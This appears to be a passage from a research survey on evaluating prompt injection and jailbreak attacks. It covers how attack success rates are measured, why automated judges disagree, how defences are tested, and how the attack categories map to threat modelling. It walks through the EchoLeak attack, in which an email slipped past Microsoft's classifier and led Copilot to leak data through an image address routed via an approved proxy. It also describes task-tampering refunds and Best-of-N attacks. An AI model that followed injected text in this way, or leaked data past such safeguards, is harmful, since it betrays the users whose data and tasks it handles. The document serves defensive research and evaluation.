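Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of the chance of success under a threat model, which they write as M = (s, D, C). Here s is the true criterion for success, D is the distribution of attackers' goals, and C is the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can change. In practice, testers replace s with a judge and D with a finite list of harmful requests. They also choose how to combine several attempts at one request into a single success or failure.

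Comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that it makes sense to compare the two quantities being estimated. *Measurement validity* means each ASR accurately measures its own quantity. A larger sample guarantees neither, since it may only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison between GCG and Generation Exploitation, a method that varies the settings a model uses to choose its words. On one version of Llama 2, the reported ASR was 89 per cent for Generation Exploitation and 31 per cent for GCG. But Generation Exploitation had 392 responses to each request (eight at each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising. GCG had one. If every attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one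 of 392 works is

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98 per cent.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for single attempts stayed at about 20 per cent at all but the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. They also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to the smaller model, 50 times each, and at least one attempt worked for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88 per cent on that model, also with about 50 attempts, although that study used a different judge.

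Competitions often count attempts instead of goals. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and the ASR ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. An attacker who made 200 independent attempts, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of success, would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The competition also required the agent to conceal the harmful action. Without that requirement, the same attempts would give an equal or higher ASR.

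Measurement can also be invalid because the test requests don't match the stated goal. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from another study that were written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high ASR on these requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

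### How the mix of attacks changes the result

A taxonomy affects an ASR by deciding which attacks belong in the test. Suppose a system fails against 5 per cent of direct injections and 40 per cent of indirect ones. One tester uses 80 per cent direct attacks and 20 per cent indirect, and another reverses the proportions:

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 per cent

0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 40 = 33 per cent

Both testers can report their result as the "prompt injection ASR". A third tester who follows Iyer and colleagues would count direct, typed attacks as jailbreaks, leave them out and report 40 per cent.

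As with detectors, the mix of attacks can change the ranking. A second system that fails against 15 per cent of each kind looks worse than the first system in the first test and much better in the second. The second system ranks higher when direct attacks make up less than about 71 per cent of the test.

Real differences between routes can be almost as large. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) found that the same attack succeeded 18 per cent of the time as a follow-up message but 53 per cent of the time in retrieved text. At these rates, the two mixes would give overall success rates of 25 and 46 per cent.

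Reporting results separately for each route solves this problem, because readers can then calculate the result for any mix of attacks they expect to face. This works only if everyone uses the same definitions of the routes, which a common taxonomy would provide. It also assumes that the attacks within each category are similar enough for a single rate to describe them.

### What defences claim and what testers tried

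Recent defences vary in how closely their tests match their claims. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) presents InstruCoT, which trains a model to reason about the instructions in its input. TRACER trains a model on attacks that arrive by different routes. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) present a method that selects text by its relevance to the user's question and needs no training. DRIFT (2025) removes suspected injections from what an agent reads and checks the agent's tool calls against a plan. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested DRIFT on attacks that earlier benchmarks mostly leave out.

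| Defence | Attack named in the claim | Attacks tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstruCoT | Prompt injection | Direct and indirect injection, reported separately | Small, though averages depend on the choice of attacks |
| TRACER | Indirect prompt injection | Injections added to school maths problems, in the headline result | Attacks that make an agent leak data or take a harmful action |
| MINE | Indirect prompt injection, with an "attack-agnostic" method | Three question-answering datasets, and InjecAgent | Any style of attack missing from the four datasets |
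| DRIFT | Injection against LLM agents | Benchmarks that mostly plant orders to do a different task | False claims that corrupt the user's own task |

InstruCoT's tests match its claim fairly well. On one version of Llama 3, InstruCoT resisted an average of 94.9 per cent of direct injections across ten attacks, and at least 90 per cent for each attack. Competing defences were much less consistent. PromptArmor, for example, which detects and removes suspected injections, resisted between 15.3 and 94.0 per cent, depending on the attack.

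The ranking of the defences therefore depends on which direct injections a tester includes. Across all ten attacks, PromptArmor averaged 55.4 per cent and another defence, ISE, averaged 66.5. On just the four attacks that give a plain order or tell the model to ignore its instructions, PromptArmor would average 32 per cent and ISE 73. On just the three that pretend the original task is finished or combine several tricks, PromptArmor would average 87 per cent and ISE 64. All of these attacks have the same label, so agreeing on a definition of direct injection would not settle which defence is better.

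TRACER's two headline results are easy to confuse. On a model with 3 billion parameters, it cut the ASR for retrieved text from 65.5 to 6.1 per cent. A version trained on both retrieved text and tool outputs had an average ASR of 13.9 per cent across routes. Comparing the 6.1 per cent figure with another defence's average across routes would therefore make TRACER look more effective than it is. Mishra and colleagues themselves argue that developers should train and test defences on every route by which text can arrive.

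MINE's claim to be "attack-agnostic" could mean that the method needs no examples of attacks, which is true by design, or that it works against any attack, which results on four datasets cannot establish. MINE selects text by relevance, so it may well fail when the attack is itself relevant. For example, a false report that the office voted for a certain tea is relevant to a question about the kitchen.

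Zhang and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on agents. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and says that the shop's order record determines the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites a false policy that would raise it to $1,074.99. They call this *task tampering*, because the attack changes an amount in a task the agent already has to do rather than giving it a new task.

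They count this as indirect prompt injection because the buyer is trying to influence a decision that the user assigned to another source. It also fits the working definition, because the false policy leads the agent to depart from the user's instructions. A definition that requires an injection to contain an instruction would exclude it. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false answer would be ordinary misinformation, even by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

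Their benchmark has 90 cases. Within each case the harmful outcome stays the same but the planted text varies, for example by ordering the refund outright or by falsely stating that $1,074.99 is the authorised total. They tested five models with several defences, including three others from recent research. Progent checks tool calls against rules written by an LLM, CaMeL tracks where each value came from, and ARGUS checks for trustworthy evidence before allowing an action.

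| Defence | ASR, all attacks | ASR, orders | ASR, false claims about the current state | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| DRIFT | 7.0% | 2.5% | 11.4% | 88.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 12.4% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 8.1% | 12.3% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

DRIFT cut the success rate of injected orders by 83 per cent, but of false claims about the current state by only 39 per cent. A benchmark containing only orders would therefore overstate DRIFT's protection against other injections. When the part of DRIFT that removes suspected injections ran alone, it completely removed 78 to 85 per cent of the orders in the two models examined in detail, but only 26 to 34 per cent of the false claims about the current state or about what a value meant.

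Progent made little difference because a tampered refund uses the same tool as a correct one. CaMeL's very low attack success rate is also misleading by itself, because its agent completes only 13 per cent of its ordinary tasks and so has few chances to do harm.

These results are good evidence that the choice of attacks matters, because the models, cases and scoring stayed the same. They are weaker evidence of how each defence would perform when set up as its makers intended. Zhang and colleagues adapted the defences to their own benchmark and wrote CaMeL's policies themselves, which may explain some of its failures on ordinary tasks.

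*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 LLMs in 56 attack scenarios and found a similar gap in safety classifiers built for chat, which transfer poorly to attacks planted in an agent's surroundings. Good results on any fixed set of attacks are also limited evidence of robustness, because testers have often overturned a defence's reported results by adapting their attacks to it.

### Judges disagree about the same responses

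Even when two tests use identical attacks, different judges can produce very different ASRs. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge will on average report

expected ASR = (share of successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

They give an example of two systems that both fail against half of all attacks, with a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each. The judge could still report an attack success rate of 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. This would happen if it caught 76 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of failed ones on the first system, but caught 90 per cent and wrongly flagged 30 per cent on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

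Repeated attempts make this worse. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless responses as successful attacks would have a 98 per cent chance of flagging at least one in 392 harmless responses, if its errors were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar effect for Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

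*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied several existing judges to the same 330 responses to jailbreaks. The table shows the ASR that some of these judges would report, calculated from their published accuracy figures.

| Judge | Share of the responses counted as successful |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 22% |
| A search for refusal phrases, followed by Llama Guard | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | About 8% |
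| HarmBench's trained classifier | 35% |
| JailbreakRadar | 92% |

The spread would probably be smaller in an ordinary test, because Huang and colleagues removed explicit refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge. Some of it also comes from different definitions of success. Huang and colleagues' human labels require a complete answer to the harmful question, while JailbreakRadar accepts an incomplete one, so the 92 per cent includes differences in definition as well as mistakes.

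The model behind a judge matters too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same 330 responses and on another set of 400, using one underlying model for the five judges that needed one. StrongREJECT scored 85.0 per cent on F1, which combines the share of successes a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. It had scored 37.5 per cent in Huang and colleagues' test on the 330 responses. The two studies used different underlying models and randomness settings, and may have differed in other ways.

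JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions, did best on both sets, with accuracies of 92.3 and 95.2 per cent. JailbreakBench's judge was wrong about 48 of the 330 responses, but its mistakes mostly cancelled out, so its ASR would have been 25.8 per cent, close to the 22.1 per cent from the human labels. A plausible ASR therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate. Mu also notes that each dataset came from the developers of one of the six judges and may reflect those developers' assumptions about what counts as a jailbreak.

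In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared judges on 596 other responses with human labels. Three general-purpose LLMs caught between 6 and 65 per cent of the harmful responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4 per cent but also flagged more harmless ones.

### Does a wrong answer count?

Judges disagree partly about what a jailbreak has to achieve. Suppose a model agrees to write malicious code, but the code doesn't run. Someone studying whether safety training holds would call this a success for the attacker because the model complied, while someone studying whether the attacker gained anything useful would call it a failure.

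Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) take the second view in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Their judge, SEAV, splits a response into steps, checks each step against web sources, and checks whether the steps are in a workable order. They ran it on samples of multi-step responses that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks.

| Dataset | Labelled successful | Rejected by SEAV | Share rejected |
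|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 26 | 51.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 17 | 34.7% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 15 | 22.1% |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0 | 0.0% |

Wu and colleagues describe these as disagreements with the original labels rather than confirmed errors. The samples are small, and SEAV also makes mistakes. It accepted 42.2 per cent of a set of responses in which models deliberately gave wrong answers, while five other methods accepted between 57 and 96 per cent. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that for some requests, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, any answer other than a refusal should count as a safety failure.

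*A Coin Flip for Safety* takes the first view. Its 6,642 human labels count a response as harmful if the model complied, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. Against these labels, four automated judges performed only slightly better than chance on average. However, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the test left out most of the easy cases. The result therefore doesn't show that these judges would perform close to chance on everything a model writes.

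A defence could look effective by one standard and useless by the other. If it made a model give wrong answers instead of refusing, the ASR might fall sharply under SEAV, while a judge that scores compliance would show no improvement. Both results could be correct, but subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

### Recording the whole configuration

To address these problems, Hong and colleagues record each result as a configuration, ⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩, of the target model, attack, defence, dataset and judge. They treat an ASR as a property of this whole configuration, not of the attack or defence alone. Each part includes its settings, such as the number of queries allowed or the text given to the judge. Two results are directly comparable only when all the relevant parts and settings match.

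They tested 11 models with up to 20 attacks and nine defences. Some methods need access to the inside of a model, so not every combination was possible. Counting "no attack" and "no defence" as options, the number of combinations was

(6 models × 17 attacks × 6 defences) + (5 models × 21 attacks × 10 defences) = 1,662.

Each combination used the same 100 harmful requests, and three automated judges scored the responses.

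RPO is a defence that adds optimised safety text to the prompt, and whether it appears to help depends on the judge. It increased the ASR by an average of 3.2 percentage points when measured with the main judge, but reduced it by 2.0 points when measured with a simple check for refusal phrases. It reduced the ASR by 0.8 points when measured with HarmBench's judge, which is too little to distinguish from no effect.

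A defence's measured effect also depends on the attack. As scored by the main judge, RPO cut the success rates of two attacks by 36.2 points each but raised those of four others by 14.6 to 25.5 points. A researcher who had tested only the first two attacks could have honestly reported that RPO was a strong defence against jailbreaks.

Even the same named attack can have different ASRs. ABJAttack, for example, uses an assistant LLM to write part of the prompt, and its ASR against the same target model ranged from 27 to 61 per cent depending on the assistant. Hong and colleagues then used HarmBench's judge to score the same saved responses twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the full attack prompt. The two ASRs differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

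The study also gives a reason to doubt averages for whole attack categories. On models whose internals attackers could not see, attacks that transform or disguise the prompt had an advantage of 2.3 points. Excluding CodeChameleon, one of these attacks, turned this into a disadvantage of 1.7 points. Hong and colleagues therefore don't rank the categories.

A low ASR can also mean that the model failed to understand the attack. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2 per cent of the plain requests, but to an average of 24.8 per cent after attacks had rewritten them. In some cases it couldn't decode the rewritten request.

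Hong and colleagues tested only single-message jailbreaks and had no human labels to check which judge was right. Their results are therefore better evidence that configurations matter than of any defence's true effect.

### How much could a common taxonomy fix?

A common taxonomy could remove differences caused by pooling unlike attacks under one name. If both testers in the invented example reported 5 per cent for direct injection and 40 per cent for indirect, their results would no longer differ. A common taxonomy could also bring developers' claims closer to what they tested, because a developer who had to say whether "indirect injection" included false claims as well as orders would find it harder to present a test of one as a test of both.

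A taxonomy could also resolve some of the disagreement between judges, but only if it classified outcomes as well as attacks. "The model complied" and "the model gave usable help" could then be separate results. Most of the schemes compared here have no categories for outcomes.

Matching labels would not make a result from one attempt comparable with a result from 392, correct a judge that misreads responses, or reveal which assistant had written an attack. Attacks within a category would also still differ in strength, as PromptArmor's results against direct injection show. Finer categories would reduce those differences, but if they were made fine enough, they would amount to a list of individual attacks.

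Nobody appears to have measured how much each cause contributes to making published defence claims incomparable. The largest differences described here, including the 92-point spread between judges and the 71 to 87 points from changing a judge's input, were measured on fixed responses, so relabelling the attacks could not have reduced them. Those tests used unusually difficult responses, and judges may usually have a much smaller effect. But the tests show that two defence papers could define every attack the same way and still report success rates that cannot be compared.

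## Do the mismatches mislead threat modelling?

Security teams use *threat modelling* to decide what they are defending a system against, then choose controls to match. Published categories offer a shortcut, because many come with a typical attacker and a list of recommended controls. A team that starts from the wrong category may therefore prepare for the wrong attacker.

### What a team takes from a label

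Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe seven kinds of attacker and list typical attacks and defences for each. Three of these attackers roughly correspond to jailbreaks, indirect injection and training-data poisoning. *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, a Japanese translation of OWASP's entry, adds advice on who should fix what. Developers should guard against injection through system prompts and input handling, whereas preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

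The table combines these sources. The rows on harm and failure are inferences from the working definitions.

| Question | Jailbreak | Indirect injection | Poisoning of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | The user | Someone who controls material the system reads | Someone who can influence the training data |
| Who is harmed? | Often an outsider, such as the target of a scam | Usually the user or the user's employer | Potentially anyone who uses the model |
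| What fails? | Safety training | The separation of instructions from other material | Checks on the data |
| Who owns the fix? | Mainly the model's maker | Mainly the application's developer | Whoever assembles the data |
| Which controls apply? | Refusal training, output filters, rate limits | Labels showing where text came from, lists of approved sources, limited privileges | Records of where data came from, signed datasets, scans for poisoning |

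Mistaking an indirect injection for a jailbreak would be one of the more damaging confusions, because it treats the user, who is the victim, as the attacker. A company that made this mistake might suspend the account of the user whose data the attacker stole.

In direct injection, the attacker is the user whether the attack is labelled a prompt injection or a jailbreak, but the label can change who is expected to fix the problem. If the bank whose chatbot gave tax advice calls the attack a jailbreak, it may wait for the model's maker to retrain the model, even if the bank set the rule against tax advice in its own system prompt.

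Calling an indirect injection "retrieval poisoning" probably matters much less. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list both under the same attacker, with the same defences. Confusing retrieval poisoning with training-data poisoning is riskier. A company that buys a finished model might decide that "data poisoning" is the seller's problem and let anyone add pages to the shared folder the model retrieves from.

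### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. In June, Fortune (2025) described the attack, EchoLeak, as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim didn't have to interact with the email.

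*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts without reproducing it. The email presented its instructions as a routine request to the employee, which got it past Microsoft's injection classifier. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker.

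Microsoft had two other safeguards that should have prevented this. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed the format the attacker used. The other allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from other sites on request.

Under the working definitions, EchoLeak is an indirect injection. It is also retrieval poisoning, because the attacker added a document to a store that Copilot searches. It isn't a jailbreak, since the attacker wanted private data rather than content that safety training forbids.

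The people who handled the incident used other names for the attack. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation". Microsoft's entry in the public register of software flaws, reproduced by GCVE (2025), is titled "Information Disclosure Vulnerability" but describes the attack as "AI command injection". Labels in italics are inferences from how each scheme sorts attacks.

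| Scheme or source | Classification of EchoLeak | What the classification describes |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 2023 list, applied by Reddy and Gujral | Five categories, spread over six steps | The weakness at each step |
| MITRE ATLAS | *Prompt injection, followed by exfiltration* | What the attacker does, in order |
| NIST | *Indirect prompt injection, to extract private information* | The attacker's goal and access |
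| PIAtlas | Instruction manipulation and social engineering | How the email is worded |
| Microsoft | Command injection and information disclosure | The method and the result |
| Ravia | LLM scope violation | The boundary that the attack crosses |

None of these contradicts the others, and a team could use all six. The risk comes from using only one.

### Do the recommended controls differ?

Reddy and Gujral matched each step of EchoLeak to OWASP categories and to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The table simplifies their mapping.

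| Step | OWASP category (2023) | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Prompt injection | Input validation, spam protection, monitoring |
| Copilot retrieves it | Excessive agency | Least privilege (giving a system only the access it needs) |
| Copilot's answer includes an outside address | Insecure output handling; sensitive information disclosure | Limits on where information can flow, protection of the network boundary |
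| A trusted service fetches that address | The same two | The same, with tighter control of access points |
| Copilot doesn't mention the email | Overreliance | Audit records |

A team that filed EchoLeak only under prompt injection would take its controls from the top row. Microsoft already had an input classifier, and the email got past it. The other rows list ways to limit the damage after that happens.

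PIAtlas is also a poor guide to controls when used alone. For the two classes it assigns to EchoLeak, Damianakis and Psounis recommend detecting when a model has drifted from its task, training it to rank instructions and resist persuasion, and checking claims of authority outside the prompt. These controls all aim to stop the model from obeying the email, and none would block the image once the model had obeyed. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that many of the attacks they examined worked because of how they were delivered, which their taxonomy deliberately leaves out.

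Microsoft's entry also cites CWE-74, a category in a standard list of software weaknesses. It covers failures to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. This fits the second half of EchoLeak quite well, because Copilot's answer contained formatting that the employee's software acted on. But it fits the email badly, because the instructions were in ordinary business prose with no special characters to neutralise.

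Reddy and Gujral also estimated which defences would stop the zero-click leak. They expected four to work: lists of allowed web addresses, a strict policy on where images can come from, a controlled proxy for media, and human approval. They expected two to fail, which were separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt and using only internal sources by default. They did not test these estimates, and the last is not entirely consistent with their statement elsewhere that EchoLeak would fail "by design" if Copilot never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The strict image policy would also work only if it excluded the Teams service, which Microsoft's real policy allowed.

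A simpler problem is that OWASP's codes change between editions. Reddy and Gujral use the 2023 numbers, in which LLM02 is insecure output handling, LLM06 is sensitive information disclosure and LLM08 is excessive agency. If the 2026 numbers follow the order in which SC Media lists the categories, LLM02 is now sensitive information disclosure, LLM06 is unbounded consumption and LLM08 is hidden context exposure. Of the five categories in the mapping, only prompt injection has kept its number. Someone who looked up LLM06 in the new list would find advice about uncontrolled resource use instead of data leaks.

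Such a mistake could spread into other frameworks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's, MITRE ATLAS and the EU AI Act. The crosswalk saves a team a lot of work if it starts from the right entry, but a team that starts from the wrong one will carry the error into every framework it consults.

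Labels can mislead even when they come from a recognised vocabulary. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, links EchoLeak's entry in the register to an attack that it tags as prompt injection, poisoning of an agent's memory and a user opening a malicious link. A team relying on the last two tags might clear its assistant's saved notes and train its staff not to click on links, but neither step would have stopped EchoLeak. Aviatrix also lists the flaw as exploited in the wild, whereas the GCVE record shows no exploitation.

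### Starting from assets and access

One reply is that inconsistent attack names should do little harm, because a good threat model begins with what is worth protecting and who can reach it, not with the name of an attack. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang take roughly this view. They want a team to ask where in the system an attack arises, which trust boundary fails and what authority the model has.

Willison (2025) explained EchoLeak in these terms, as a case of the "lethal trifecta", in which a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) now gives similar advice. Steve Wilson, who founded its top 10 list, recommends assuming AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable limits on what it can access, decide and do.

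This approach works well for EchoLeak. The assets were an employee's emails and files. An outsider could email the employee, and Copilot read both that email and the files. A team could have worked this out from a description of the product, without deciding whether the attack was injection or poisoning. It would then have known to look for ways that data could leave.

Finding the route out of the system was harder. Microsoft had already restricted links and images, so a team diagramming the system might reasonably have marked that route as closed. To see that it was open, someone had to know that an approved service would fetch material from unapproved sites.

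Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which a model hides private data in a web address. A team that knew about those cases would have had good reason to test every way that Copilot's answers could trigger a request to an outside site. Shared names make such cases easier to find, so teams can learn what has gone wrong in similar systems, and this matters more than their use in describing a system.

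### Scoring the severity of an attack

Agreeing on a name doesn't guarantee agreement about access. The GCVE record for EchoLeak contains two severity scores, both calculated with CVSS, a standard formula that rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high).

Both scores accompany the same description of the attack, and both reflect that it is easy to carry out, that the attacker needs no account, that the victim doesn't have to do anything, and that it exposes a lot of confidential information. In Microsoft's score, the attack also reaches beyond the vulnerable component and slightly compromises data integrity. In the database's score, it does neither. Under the CVSS formula, changing only the answer about reach would raise the database's score from 7.5 to 8.6. Most of the gap therefore comes from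 a disagreement about which boundary the attack crosses, and an approach based on assets and access has to answer that question too.

Jailbreaks may be rated on a different scale. In 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a framework for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". This is somewhat broader than the working definition, because Anthropic's safeguards include separate classifiers, access controls and monitoring as well as the model's safety training. A prompt that got past a classifier could therefore count as a jailbreak even if retraining the model would not be the right fix.

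The framework scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of target or task does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), which assessors can raise but not lower. If the answer to the first question is "no further", scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could have done so would be severe. Today the same output would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

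EchoLeak would be hard to place on this scale because its sender gained access to somebody else's files rather than hacking expertise, and none of the four questions covers whose data an attack exposes. CVSS has the opposite gap. A jailbreak that got a model to write malware for its own user might not expose, alter or disable anything in the system itself, so it could score at or near zero on CVSS. The choice between "jailbreak" and "injection" could matter a great deal here, because it may determine which scale a team uses.

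The definition of "jailbreak" might also determine who hears about an incident. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, has called for the government to collect reports of jailbreaks centrally and assess their severity. An office that used the working definition would have no reason to collect reports of EchoLeak, while one that used a looser definition might receive reports of every kind of prompt injection.

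Anthropic leaves attacks that extract a system prompt out of its framework because it doesn't regard them as cybersecurity risks, and it publishes its own system prompts anyway. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that the danger depends on what the prompt contains. Leaking general guidance on behaviour may do little harm, but leaking a password would be harmful. A team that copied Anthropic's exclusion without checking its own prompts could miss a real risk.

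### What security teams have done

Microsoft's response to EchoLeak is weak evidence that a narrow label doesn't have to lead to a narrow fix. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work, and it began removing certain links and embedded images from incoming material. These changes went beyond improving the classifier that had missed the email. But Microsoft had a detailed report from the people who found the flaw, so it didn't have to rely on a category.

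Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's 2026 list, for the third time running, despite relatively few recorded incidents. The 2026 edition also drew on data from thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by the OWASP GenAI Security Project, said that expert judgement and the incident data matched most clearly on excessive agency, which came third.

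Labelling could explain part of the difference between the ranking and the record. For example, counting incidents by their titles in the public register would put EchoLeak under information disclosure, even though its description would place it under injection. Injections may also be rare, or victims may not notice them, and the ranking doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

It also can't show whether confused terms lead teams to choose worse controls. Pillar Security claims in the title of its post that they cause security teams "real risks", but this is a vendor's opinion rather than a measurement. A researcher could measure the effect by giving several teams the same description of a system and an attack, changing only the attack's label, and comparing the controls they choose. EchoLeak is a poor substitute because the people who classified it already knew how it worked,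 whereas a team planning a new product has to choose its categories before an attack happens.

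## What must a taxonomy do to support comparison?

Confusion over the names of attacks is older than LLMs. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) complained that organisations gathered much information about attacks but couldn't combine or compare it because each used its own terms. Even "computer virus" had no accepted definition. Their answer and later research on how to build taxonomies are a useful starting point for classifying LLM attacks.

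### What older work asked for

Howard and Longstaff listed six characteristics of a good taxonomy. Its categories should be mutually exclusive (no overlaps), exhaustive (no gaps), unambiguous, repeatable (different people get the same result), accepted and useful. They warned that any taxonomy is an approximation and will fall short on some of these.

Mutual exclusivity is the first criterion to fail when attackers combine techniques. Howard and Longstaff pointed out that a virus can contain a logic bomb (code that waits for a set time or event), so a list with both terms overlaps. Even if every method on the list were distinct, an attack could still fit several categories, because real attackers use several methods at once. People classifying the attack then have to choose between categories, and their results are no longer unambiguous or repeatable.

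Howard and Longstaff dealt with this by describing the parts of an attack instead of giving it one label. An attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, and so performs an action on a target to get an unauthorised result. They list 8 kinds of tool, 3 of vulnerability, 11 of action, 7 of target and 5 of result. These 34 terms can describe up to

8 × 3 × 11 × 7 × 5 = 9,240

combinations, although many would make no sense. They use a separate term, "incident", for a group of related attacks.

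Hunt and Hansman (2005) also classified attacks along several dimensions: vector, target, vulnerability and payload. A worm that spreads by email and deletes files can therefore be classified under both "email" and "deletion". Applegate and Stavrou note that the scheme also allows further dimensions.

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) proposed a procedure to make taxonomy design less haphazard. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) set out that procedure as a flow chart. The designer first picks a meta-characteristic, the basic property from which all the categories must follow, and then decides when to stop revising, before drawing up any categories. The designer can start the categories from either theory or examples.

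*An Improved Method for Taxonomy Development*, which extends this procedure, defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions and requires each object to have exactly one value on each. This rule works well for the time of an attack but badly for technique, because a single message can use two techniques, such as a cipher and a fictional character.

MLCommons and PIAtlas differ in how they classify attacks that combine techniques. Maple and colleagues adapted the stopping rules of Nickerson and colleagues for the MLCommons taxonomy, and stop revising only when every attack they collected fits exactly one leaf. However, they set aside combined attacks with no dominant technique, so their categories are mutually exclusive but not exhaustive. In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis instead label each span, the shortest stretch of text that changes one aspect of the attack. The classes therefore rarely overlap,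 even when an attack has several. Only obfuscation can share a span with another class, because it rewrites that span's words.

### Eight criteria

The following criteria are a new proposal that draws on this older work and on the problems with benchmarks, detectors and defence claims described above. They leave out "accepted" because designers cannot build acceptance into a scheme. They are meant only for comparing attacks and test results, and a taxonomy that explains risks to a company's board might need different criteria.

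| Criterion | How to test it |
|---|---|
| A stated unit and scope | Give a stranger ten texts and ask how many attacks they contain |
| One question per field | Look for two values that can both be true because they answer different questions |
| Placement by observable facts | See whether two people can settle a disagreement by pointing to the evidence |
| A rule for combined attacks | Take an attack with two techniques and check what to record and how to count it |
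| Published agreement | Have people who didn't write the rules label the same sample separately, and publish the results for each field |
| Coverage with its denominator | Try to recalculate the percentage from the published lists |
| Versioned identifiers and a crosswalk | Take a code from an old edition and find its current equivalent |
| Rules for adding and merging categories | Give two people the same new attack and see whether they make the same decision |

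A taxonomy needs a *unit* because counts mean nothing without one. If someone sends an email with two malicious instructions to 50 people, that could count as 1, 2, 50 or 100 attacks. It also needs a stated *scope* so that readers don't take a missing category as a sign that nobody attacks that way.

*One question per field* keeps different axes apart. "Indirect" and "obfuscated" can both describe one email, so they belong in separate fields.

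A taxonomy should define its classes by observable facts, because people can agree on what a text contains even when they disagree about why it works. Damianakis and Psounis give each class a test that a labeller can apply using only the text. The labeller decodes any hidden text first, since the other tests depend on reading it, and checks for a plain instruction last. Short rules cover many borderline cases. For example, asking a model to translate a harmful request is instruction manipulation, while writing the request in another language is obfuscation. An instruction in a web page's hidden comments is a matter of delivery, but invisible characters that reach the model are obfuscation.

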